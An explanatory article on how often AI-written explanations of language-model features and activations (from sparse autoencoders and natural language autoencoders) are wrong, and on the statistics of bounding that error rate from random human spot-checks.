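# Statistical guarantees from human spot-checks of automated interpretability output

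## What are automated explanations, and what is a human spot-check of them?

Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to describe, in ordinary language, what the internal parts of other AI systems do. Developers decide how a language model learns, but training produces the model's billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model works by reading them directly. AI-written descriptions offer a way to understand it, but millions now exist, and people have time to check only a small share. If reviewers read five hundred descriptions and find three mistakes, how much they can conclude about the rest depends on how they picked the five hundred and what they had agreed to count as a mistake.

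### From internal activity to a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A neuron is a single number in this list. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that, in practice, neurons are active for many unrelated things, rather than each tracking one concept as researchers had first hoped.

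Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = φ(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Vf + c

Training sets the numbers in W, V, b and c so that x̂ comes close to x, while φ, often together with a penalty, keeps most entries of f at zero. Each position in f is a feature (many papers say "latent"), and the size of its entry at a given token is how strongly the feature is active there. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. "Component" means any part of a model that gets its own explanation, whether a neuron or a feature.

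*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for the Qwen family of models, includes a 64-layer model with about 80,000 features per layer, or roughly 5.2 million in total. The release has two such sets of features for this model. A model may well distinguish more concepts than that. Google DeepMind guessed "millions or even billions".

An AI system called the explainer writes each explanation from texts on which the feature was active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran their models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, listed their activation strengths, and asked a language model for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at $200 per million features. A person spending five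 minutes on each feature would need more than 80,000 hours, or about forty working years.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) print one full example in *C2R*. Their explainer received fifteen snippets, ordered by how strongly the feature fired. The feature reached 55.5 on "round" in a description of a bowl, 55.0 on "circular" in a sentence about the cross-section of a tube, 53.0 in a snippet about circular features of the Moon's surface, and 50.0 on "round" in a description of a mosquito bite. The tube sentence also contains the word "cylindrical", on which the feature reached only 16.75. The explainer, limited to thirty words, wrote that the feature fires on "words describing round or circular shapes including round circular rounded and cylindrical".

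A second AI system then had to predict, from this explanation alone, which of fifteen new snippets would activate the feature. The explanation clearly implies that the feature will activate on a snippet about a crater with a circular structure and on one about a drawing of a Dalek with two big round holes. Another snippet mentions the eleventh round of a 2020 sports series. The explanation implies that the feature will not activate there, since a round of a competition has no shape. If the feature does activate there, it tracks the word "round" in any sense and the explanation is wrong. The original fifteen snippets can't distinguish these two possibilities, because every "round" in them refers to a shape.

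### Explanations that come without a list

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs, rewarding the verbalizer for texts that led to accurate reconstructions. An SAE has a fixed dictionary whose entries are labeled later. In an NLA, ordinary English replaces the dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it.

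An NLA writes a new text for each internal state, up to one for every token of every conversation that anyone chooses to examine, so there is no fixed set of explanations to review. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer also picks its words partly at random, so a second run on the same activation can give a different text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical to run the method over every token of a long transcript. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did cover every token of their test transcripts, which produced 4,705,657 explanations, each about 130 tokens long.

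Before sampling such output, a researcher must choose a sampling frame, the full list of explanations to sample from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript when they looked for signs that the model suspected a test. Torrielli and colleagues describe one earlier study that used only the last position before the answer and another that used eight evenly spaced positions. The choice strongly affects what the explanations contain. In Torrielli and colleagues' own data, the share of explanations that mentioned the threat under audit ranged from 1.3% to 30% on three datasets and from 68% to 86% on the fourth. These rates measure relevance rather than error, but they give good reason to doubt that an error rate from one frame would apply to another.

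An auditor of SAE features also has to define the frame, though this decision is less drastic. In one dictionary of 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of a layer's features never activated in their 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no examples to work from. On a different text collection, closer to the SAE's training data, the inactive share fell to 1%. An auditor has to state whether the frame includes inactive features and which texts were used to identify them.

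### The parts of a spot-check

A spot-check is a human review of a sample of the explanations. The auditor starts with the frame, which is the full list to sample from, such as all 5.2 million features in one Qwen set. The auditor then chooses the unit that will receive a single verdict. This is easy for SAE features, since each feature has one explanation. An NLA text makes several claims, so the auditor must decide whether to judge the whole text or each claim separately.

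The audit next requires a written standard of error that is the same for every reviewer and settled before anyone looks at the sample. The auditor then draws explanations at random, giving every explanation in the frame a known chance of selection. Features picked because someone found them interesting are not a random sample, and neither are the first thousand on the list. A reviewer compares each drawn explanation with evidence about the component, such as texts on which it is active, and marks the explanation right or wrong. A component is misexplained if its explanation is wrong by the written standard. The error rate is the share of wrong explanations in the whole frame, which the auditor does not know and wants to bound.

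### What counts as wrong

The published cases suggest that the standard for what counts as an error matters, because competent reviewers do not always recognise a bad explanation.

An explanation can be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer only the strongest examples for one feature and got a description of "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. Examples from the feature's full range produced a description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. When an AI system used each description to pick out the texts that activate the feature, it was 74% accurate with the narrow description and 93% accurate with the broader one.

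Examples from the full range do not always help, though. For a second feature, they led the explainer to describe tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity. That explanation was too broad to be useful, and its accuracy was 54%, close to guessing. An explanation based on the strongest examples for the same feature described food, often leftovers, and accuracy rose to 89%. So no way of choosing examples reliably avoids both faults.

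Some explanations fit a feature only when it is strongly active. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, this label suits only the feature's high activations, and the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. A reviewer who looks at the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly would pass the label, but would probably fail it after looking at ten texts from the whole range of activations.

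An explanation can also be right about the texts that activate a feature and wrong about what the feature does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and makes the model more likely to produce words like "cute" and "lovely", so "cats" describes its input correctly but is misleading about its effect. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. This is not an error rate, because an explanation of the input alone makes no claim about the output. But if the standard for judging explanations doesn't specify input or output, checkers will disagree over a large part of the sample. Some features are hard to describe by their input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation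 but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) distinguishes two faults in texts about internal states, such as NLA explanations. They can lose information that the activation holds or add plausible details that it does not support. Reviewers will notice an added detail more easily than a missing one. In one of Anthropic's examples, the NLA claimed that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. In another, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the input concerned Korean historical records, and the NLA named a particular source that the input never mentions. Both explanations got the theme right but included a false detail, and whether that counts as wrong depends on the standard. Reviewers can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such text for checking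 claims about what the model was privately considering.

Written standards exist, though often as instructions for AI judges. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the judge to grade from 1 to 5 whether the marked words share a property. The top grade requires that nearly all of them express the same clear property, with no material counterexamples. The judge must be conservative about vague explanations such as "things" or "important words", and may accept a list of terms only if they describe one unified property. These instructions are fairly precise, but turning a grade into a verdict still requires a cut-off. The human reviewers in Paulo and colleagues' study had four options, the third being that the explanation is incomplete but present in the text. Counting that option as wrong gives a higher error rate than counting it as right, from the same answers.

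Suppose the "round" feature is also active, more weakly, on rounds of a competition. Its explanation is correct under a standard based only on the texts on which the feature is most active, but the feature is a misexplained component under a standard based on all the texts on which it is active. A statement such as "at most 2% of the explanations are wrong" therefore means very little unless it includes the standard used to judge them.

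### A proposal to review 5%

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, proposes spot-checks as the first of five layers of safeguards for automated interpretability. Auditors would randomly sample a predefined fraction of the explanations, for example 5%, and give them to human experts. The sample should cover different levels of difficulty, types of feature and mechanisms. If the experts also receive explanations that automated checks have flagged or other methods have verified, they should not know in advance which are which. This condition is sensible because a reviewer who knows that an explanation was flagged will probably look harder for a fault.

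The proposal sets no tolerated error rate, which is the highest acceptable share of wrong explanations. It also sets no confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a true bound on the error rate if auditors repeated the random draw many times. In a later layer, the pipeline is supposed to report estimated error rates alongside its findings, but the proposal doesn't specify how precise the estimates must be. An auditor who reviews 5,000 explanations and finds 40 wrong could report an estimated error rate but would have no rule for deciding whether the explanations pass.

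A simple random draw can miss a rare type, so auditors who want to guarantee that every type is covered would have to sample each group, or stratum, separately. A fixed percentage also requires very different amounts of work in different frames. Reviewing 5% means 50 reviews in a frame of 1,000, but about 262,000 for one Qwen set. At five minutes each, the larger review would take one person around eleven working years.

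### The size of human checks today

Published human checks are far smaller than that. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write explanations, reports another check. Annotators saw an explanation and two similar texts and had to say which text activates the feature.

| Study | What people judged | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether a feature would be active on new texts | 30 features, three annotators | To test an AI judge |
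| Liu and colleagues | Quality of explanations that link input to output | 40 features, two researchers | To test an AI judge |
| *SAEExplainer* | Which of two texts activates the feature | 50 features for each of three annotators | To compare explanation methods |
| Paulo and colleagues | Fit between explanation and text, on four levels | 81 explanations, 700 texts | To compare automated scores with people |
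| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Whether an NLA text shows awareness of a test | 186 explanations, two authors | To test an AI grader |

The 30 features in the first row came from dictionaries of 65,536 features each, so they are fewer than one in 2,000 of the features in even one dictionary. Small human samples have been normal from early on. In EleutherAI's 2024 work on the same kind of pipeline, models explained 350 features and one person labelled 35 by hand.

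Besides being small, most of these studies measured something other than an error rate. Jin and colleagues' annotators wrote their own explanations and made predictions from them, and their 97.3% agreement with the AI judge is evidence about the judge. The 186 NLA texts were used to check whether a grader could recognise mentions of a test, not whether those mentions were true of the model. *SAEExplainer* comes closer to a spot-check. Using its explanations, annotators chose the right text 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. But an explanation that is too narrow can still pass this kind of test if the activating text happens to fit it.

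## How often are the explanations wrong?

Published measurements range from about 4% of statements wrong to more than 90%, depending on the kind of explanation and the standard used to judge it. An auditor needs at least a rough idea of the rate before drawing a sample. If one explanation in ten thousand is wrong, reviewers who check a few hundred will probably find no mistakes, and the audit can only try to show that mistakes are rare. If one in ten is wrong, reviewers will find mistakes almost at once, and the audit can more usefully estimate how many there are.

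### An early test on neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the explanation alone and comparing the prediction with the real activity. About 1,700 explanations, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested a random sample of 300 of these more strictly.

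They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. To test the "everything" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test the "nothing else" part, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. Over 95% of the test sentences were valid when checked by hand, and the researchers left out the faulty and ambiguous ones.

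Precision is the share of cases fitting the explanation in which the neuron is in fact active. Recall is the share of cases activating the neuron that the explanation covers. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and falls towards 0 if either one does. The 300 explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, then, a neuron was inactive in 36% of the cases where its explanation implied activity, and the explanation missed half of the cases where the neuron was active. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, explained as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself", and was also active in a sentence about a doorknob.

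The average F1 of 0.56 puts a lower bound on the error rate, though F1 is not itself an error rate. Because F1 ranges from 0 to 1, at most 56% of the explanations could have been perfect. If anything less than perfect counts as wrong, at least 44% were wrong. If an F1 of 0.8 or higher counts as correct, at least 30% were still wrong.

These explanations scored high because the original scoring used only ten text snippets per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". All five of the strongest snippets contain "2000", as the explanation predicts. The mistake shows up only if a random snippet contains "2001". If one snippet in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, although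 its precision is only 0.5 when half of the test cases contain "2001". A human reviewer who looks at the same ten snippets would pass it too.

The neurons themselves may be part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to sixteen neurons with similar explanations, F1 rose to 0.73, but a classifier fitted to sixteen random neurons reached 0.69. At that group size, the explanations hardly helped identify neurons that carry a concept. Both the explainer and the practice of explaining single neurons are now out of date, so these figures are best treated as historical.

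### Features from sparse autoencoders

SAE features should be easier to explain, but no one seems to have published an error rate for a whole dictionary of them. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, points to the main reason: SAE features have no ground-truth explanations to check against, and different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature. Some features activate on a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern. No short explanation of such a feature can be right, so an auditor must decide in advance whether to count it as an error or exclude it from the sampling frame.

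*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides partial evidence. Researchers trained a model to explain features, and an AI judge compared its explanations with labels from the usual automated pipeline. The researchers then examined the cases that the judge gave the lowest score, 0. They attributed 43.5% of these to poor original labels, 27% to the new explainer, 18% to very rarely active features and 11% to the judge. In one case, the original label mentioned algorithmic processes, but the feature tracked phrases that compare or contrast ideas.

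The 43.5% is a share of disagreements and would be far too high as an error rate for all features. Multiplying it by the share of features that scored 0 gives a minimum error rate. If a fifth of features scored 0, for example, at least 8.7% of all features would have poor labels. The true figure could be higher because two explainers can agree on the same wrong answer.

The human test in *SAEExplainer* allows another rough estimate. Annotators picked the wrong one of two texts in 12.7% of cases. If good explanations always led to the right choice and bad ones left annotators to guess, half of the guesses would be wrong, so about 25% of the explanations would be bad. Both assumptions are crude. Careless annotators would make this estimate too high, and narrow explanations that pass by luck would make it too low. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with an error rate below several percent.

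The error rate can be much higher if an explanation must also distinguish its feature from the others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzes 722 features that people had carefully labeled by hand after seeing when each was active. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns". All of these labels could be true, but 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature, so most of the explanations fail the stricter standard.

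The same happens if the standard includes what a feature does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, which can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some SAE features were much more active when a particular name was the answer. A label giving that name would describe their activity well but would be wrong as a claim that the model needs them, because the model still preferred the right name on 98% of test prompts after Munigety removed fifteen of these features at once.

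Researchers can construct the missing ground truth. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz and Dantas (2026) did this for image models by making pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, then checking whether the feature they had matched to that attribute responded to the change. This tests the match between a feature and a human concept, but it doesn't test a written explanation.

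### What natural language autoencoders get wrong

The evidence on NLAs is much better because researchers can check many of the claims in NLA explanations against the input text. The figures below cover only the claims they can check this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including the passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, judged whether the text supported them and sorted them by how specific they were. For example, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" counts as a theme, a claim that the text mentions a figure named Jungjong is about an entity, and a supposed quotation is a detail. Haiku's judgments were generally reliable but included some mistakes.

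Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, report that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. The rest were wrong, though most of those were at least related to the text.

Themes are easier to get right than names, because "historical records" fits many more texts than a particular name does. The activation also seems to contain more information about the theme. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained simple classifiers to read information directly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After correction for guessing, the classifiers recovered the gist of the text about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. A verbalizer that has the gist but not the name can still write a plausible name, because it is a full language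 model.

Training does little to stop this, since a wrong name from the right dynasty may help the reconstructor nearly as much as the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it most, followed by false but related claims and then unrelated false claims, though the results were noisy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* interprets this order to mean that training rewards claims for being close to the text, and that true claims do best because they are usually the closest. Dingeto's results on a released NLA for the Qwen model fit that interpretation. He changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses many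 claims that matter, but training still seems to put little pressure on the NLA to get details right.

Claims that recur across tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often a claim from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. This is probably because the subject of a text stays the same from one token to the next, while the verbalizer's invented details change. Invented details can even change within a single explanation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

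Some of this advantage may come from themes, which probably recur more often than details and are more often right anyway. An auditor who counted only repeated claims would find a lower error rate, but that rate would not cover the other claims, which users would still see when they read the full explanations.

### Does more training make it worse?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues repeated the training method on three open models and found that unsupported content grew.

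Lek and colleagues' main measure, assertion risk, is the share of checkable claims that the text contradicts or fails to support. Another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the claims and had to quote evidence from the text before calling one supported or contradicted. Assertion risk was between 76% and 93% for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and between 78% and 84% for Lek and colleagues' own versions. During training, assertion risk and the share of each explanation taken up by such claims rose by up to 11 percentage points.

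The distinction between unsupported and false claims probably explains only a little of the difference between the two results. A claim can lack support without being false, but many NLA claims are about what the text contains. A claim that the text includes a particular quotation is both unsupported and false if the quotation is not there. The other differences between the studies matter more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied three Claude models with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, while Lek and colleagues studied much smaller models with a different judge and different starting data.

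Zhang and Turner's experiment supports Lek and colleagues' results on small models. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade its claims on 1,000 texts, with partial credit. The average grade fell from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning to 7.6% at the end. For the same Qwen model, Lek and colleagues found that the text supported 7.4% of claims from Anthropic's released NLA and 16.3% from their own.

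So the studies do not contradict each other, but the flat rate may not hold outside the Claude models. None of the studies found that ordinary training makes a normally prepared NLA more truthful. Zhang and Turner started one NLA from deliberately false descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still wrong, yet its reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version.

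### Tests where the answer is known

All of these rates depend on an AI judge. Dingeto avoided using one by training small models on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates. Because he filled in the templates himself, he knew which facts were true and could measure which of them the activation held.

When a fact was fully readable from the activation, the NLA's explanations gave it correctly 44% to 96% of the time, depending on the training run. In the marketplace scenes, classifiers could read some facts from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the explanations gave these correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. For facts the model had not yet reached, the explanations were right no more often than chance, yet they were worded just as confidently. Missing information therefore explains only some of the errors, because the verbalizer also gets facts wrong when the activation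 contains them.

These are tiny models with a closed vocabulary, so the percentages won't carry over to a large model. But even on the easiest facts, the error rate ranged from 4% to 56% between training runs of the same method. An audit of one NLA is therefore weak evidence about another, even one trained the same way.

### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues changed the reward in their Flow-NLA, which gives the verbalizer credit when its text helps recover the activation from noisy copies. This rewards information that the usual method does not. Assertion risk fell to between 61% and 73%, so most claims still lacked support, and usefulness on their other tests was similar.

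In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for the model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps in roughly the usual way, then for 50 more steps that also directly rewarded accuracy, as graded by Claude Opus 4.8. They then took one explanation at a random position in each of 1,000 documents and had Opus grade its claims about the text. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was that the NLAs became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. However, because Opus did the grading in both training and testing, some of the gain may come from the NLAs learning what Opus accepts.

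An earlier attempt penalized false claims throughout training, which reduced them mainly by making the explanations vaguer. For a text about a Korean language program that gives out Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the penalty produced a correct but much less informative description: "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The shorter 50-step version raised vagueness only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. An auditor who compares error rates before and after such a change should also check whether the explanations are still as informative.

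Dingeto got the largest improvement by changing the model under study. He trained it so that chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations, and new NLAs for the small template models then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small but real language model, the share of stated words that were correct rose from 6% to about 45%. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and developers have to build it into training.

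### How many mistakes an auditor should expect

| Source | Statements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Predicted activations of 300 top-scoring neurons | 36% |
| *SAEExplainer* | Choices between two texts, based on SAE explanations | 13% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | NLA claims about themes | 36% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | NLA claims about entities and details | 72% and 76% |
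| Lek and colleagues | Claims from released NLAs | 76% to 93% |
| Lek and colleagues | Claims from Flow-NLA | 61% to 73% |
| Dingeto | Fully readable facts in template texts | 4% to 56% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be combined into one error rate. Most give error rates for single claims or predictions, and the rate for whole explanations can be much higher. If each NLA text makes ten claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of the texts will contain at least one false claim.

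An auditor should expect at least several percent of the explanations from today's explainers to be wrong. At a rate of 5%, a random sample of 100 contains five wrong explanations on average, and the chance of finding none is about 0.6%. An audit that required a sample with no errors would almost certainly end in failure, and the auditor would learn little new from it. It makes more sense to estimate the error rate, with a margin of error, and compare it with the highest acceptable rate.

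An error-free sample of several hundred is realistic only if the error rate is well below 1%. That would take either a much better explainer or a looser standard. Dingeto's method is an example of a much better explainer, but only for a few chosen facts in very small models. For SAE features, a looser standard might require only that the explanation fit the texts with the strongest activations. For NLAs, even ignoring every name and detail would not loosen the standard enough, since more than a third of the claims about themes were wrong.

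## What does a random sample prove about the explanations nobody read?

If reviewers check 300 randomly drawn explanations and find no mistakes, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the explanations in the whole sampling frame are wrong. This limit includes the explanations nobody read, because a higher error rate would probably have put at least one mistake in the sample. The auditor still can't identify which of the unread explanations are wrong.

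### When reviewers find no mistakes

Suppose a share p of the explanations in a very large frame is wrong. A randomly drawn explanation is correct with probability 1 − p, and n randomly drawn explanations are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 5%, a sample of 300 would be free of mistakes about twice in ten million attempts, so an auditor who finds none can safely rule out 5%. If p were 0.5%, it would happen 22% of the time, so a clean sample is no reason to rule out 0.5%. The upper bound lies between these two rates. At 95% confidence, it is the error rate that would produce a clean sample exactly 5% of the time:

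(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 explanations, the bound is 0.99%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), although medical writers had discussed it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule works well even for small samples. For 20 patients,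 it gives an upper bound of 15%, close to the exact bound of 14%.

Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that if none of n patients has a reaction, three of the next n still might. Likewise, an auditor who finds no mistakes in 300 explanations should not be too surprised to find three in the next 300.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2018) tabulates the exact bounds. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is 2.95% for a clean sample of 100 and 0.30% for a clean sample of 1,000. Raising the confidence to 99% also raises the bound, from 0.99% to 1.52% for a clean sample of 300 explanations.

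### When they find some

The same reasoning works for a sample that contains mistakes. If x of the n explanations are wrong, the upper bound is the error rate at which a sample would contain x or fewer mistakes only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k explanations from n. When x = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, the formula for a clean sample. Software solves the equation for p. Clopper and Pearson introduced this method in 1934.

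| Wrong explanations in a sample of 300 | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.56% |
| 15 | 5% | 7.6% |

Since published error rates start at several percent, the last row is the most realistic for today's explainers.

"One-sided" means that the auditor limits only the risk of setting the upper bound too low. A two-sided interval also has a lower end and splits the risk between the two ends. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in which four of twenty items are defective and the two-sided 90% interval runs from 7.1% to 40.1%. This interval leaves a 5% risk at each end, so 40.1% is also the one-sided 95% bound. Readers of an audit should check which kind it uses, because for three mistakes in 300, the one-sided 95% bound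 is 2.6%, while the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 2.9%.

A common textbook formula adds 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) to the observed rate p̂. This gives a bound of 1.9% for three mistakes in 300, which is too low, and an absurd 0% for a sample with no mistakes. NIST warns that such approximations may be too inaccurate when failures are few. The Clopper-Pearson bound always has at least its stated confidence, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that some regulators require exact methods for this reason. However, the bound is usually a little higher than it needs to be.

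### Does the size of the frame matter?

The formulas so far assume an unlimited supply of explanations. In practice an auditor draws from a finite list and doesn't draw the same explanation twice. If D of the N explanations in the frame are wrong, the first draw is correct with probability 1 − D/N, the second with probability 1 − D/(N − 1) if the first was correct, and so on. The chance of a clean sample is the product of n such terms:

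(1 − D/N) × (1 − D/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − D/(N − n + 1))

Suppose the full set contains D faulty explanations. The hypergeometric model gives the probability that a random sample includes none of them. When a sample has no faults, ASTM sets the upper bound at the smallest D for which that probability is 5% or less.

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly drawn explanations and find no mistakes. If the sample came from a frame of 100,000, the upper bound is 99 wrong explanations, or 0.099%. If it came from a frame of 10 million, the bound is about 9,980, or 0.0998%. The bounds on the error rate are almost the same, even though the first sample covers 3% of its frame and the second only 0.03%, because the chance that any one draw is a wrong explanation equals the frame's error rate, whatever the frame's size. When the sample contains more mistakes, the margin of error is multiplied by about √(1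 − n/N), where n is the sample size and N is the frame size. For the smaller frame this factor is 0.985, so covering 3% of the frame narrows the margin by only about 1.5%.

The fraction sampled matters much more for the number of wrong explanations that could remain than for the error rate. Barez, Wu and colleagues propose reviewing, for example, 5% of all explanations. If that sample is clean, the upper bound on wrong explanations is 57 in a frame of 1,000 (5.7%) and 59 in one Qwen set of 5.2 million (about 0.001%). A fixed percentage therefore gives a weak guarantee about the error rate in a small frame and an extremely strong one in a large frame.

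ASTM distinguishes a finite lot from a process that keeps producing new items. The feature explanations of one SAE form a finite lot. An NLA is more like a process, because it writes a new text each time someone runs it. A random sample of stored NLA texts supports a bound for all the stored texts. Extending that bound to future texts requires assuming that the NLA, the model and the kind of input stay the same.

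### What does 95% confidence mean?

The error rate of a finished set of explanations is a fixed number, and only the choice of sample is random. The 95% therefore applies to the sampling procedure, and is not the chance that the error rate is below the bound from a particular audit. ASTM defines confidence as the "long run proportion of cases when repeating the procedure many times". Over many audits, at least 95% of the bounds would be true, but nobody could tell from a single audit whether its bound was true.

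The two readings can differ a lot. Suppose 990 of 1,000 feature dictionaries have an error rate of 1.2% and the other ten have a rate of 0.1%. An auditor draws 300 explanations from each. About 26 of the 990 worse dictionaries will give a clean sample, and so will about seven of the ten better ones. For each clean sample, the auditor reports an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate. That bound is false for about 78% of the dictionaries with clean samples, even though the procedure gave a false bound in fewer than 3% of the 1,000 audits.

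Calculating that 78% required knowing how common good and bad dictionaries were. A Bayesian analysis expresses such knowledge, or a guess at it, as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the error rate before anyone looks at the sample. A convenient choice is the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which has about the same effect as having already seen *a* + *b* explanations, of which *a* were wrong. If reviewers then find *x* mistakes in *n* explanations, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*. The auditor can use it to calculate an upper bound that the true error rate has a 95% chance of being below.

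When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate depends heavily on the prior. For 300 explanations, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely (a = b = 1) gives a bound of 0.99%, almost the same as the confidence bound. Another standard prior for expressing ignorance (a = b = 0.5) gives 0.64%. A prior equivalent to having seen five wrong explanations in 100 gives 2.3%. The last seems the most defensible for current explainers, because finding no errors in 300 explanations would be surprising and an auditor should suspect that luck played a part.

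Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that prior knowledge can also lower the figure. In their example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new medical imaging drug. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, while a prior built around the older drug's known risk of 0.15% gives 0.11%. Priors meant to express ignorance give anything from nearly zero to 1.8%, so they conclude that such priors are not really uninformative when a sample contains no events.

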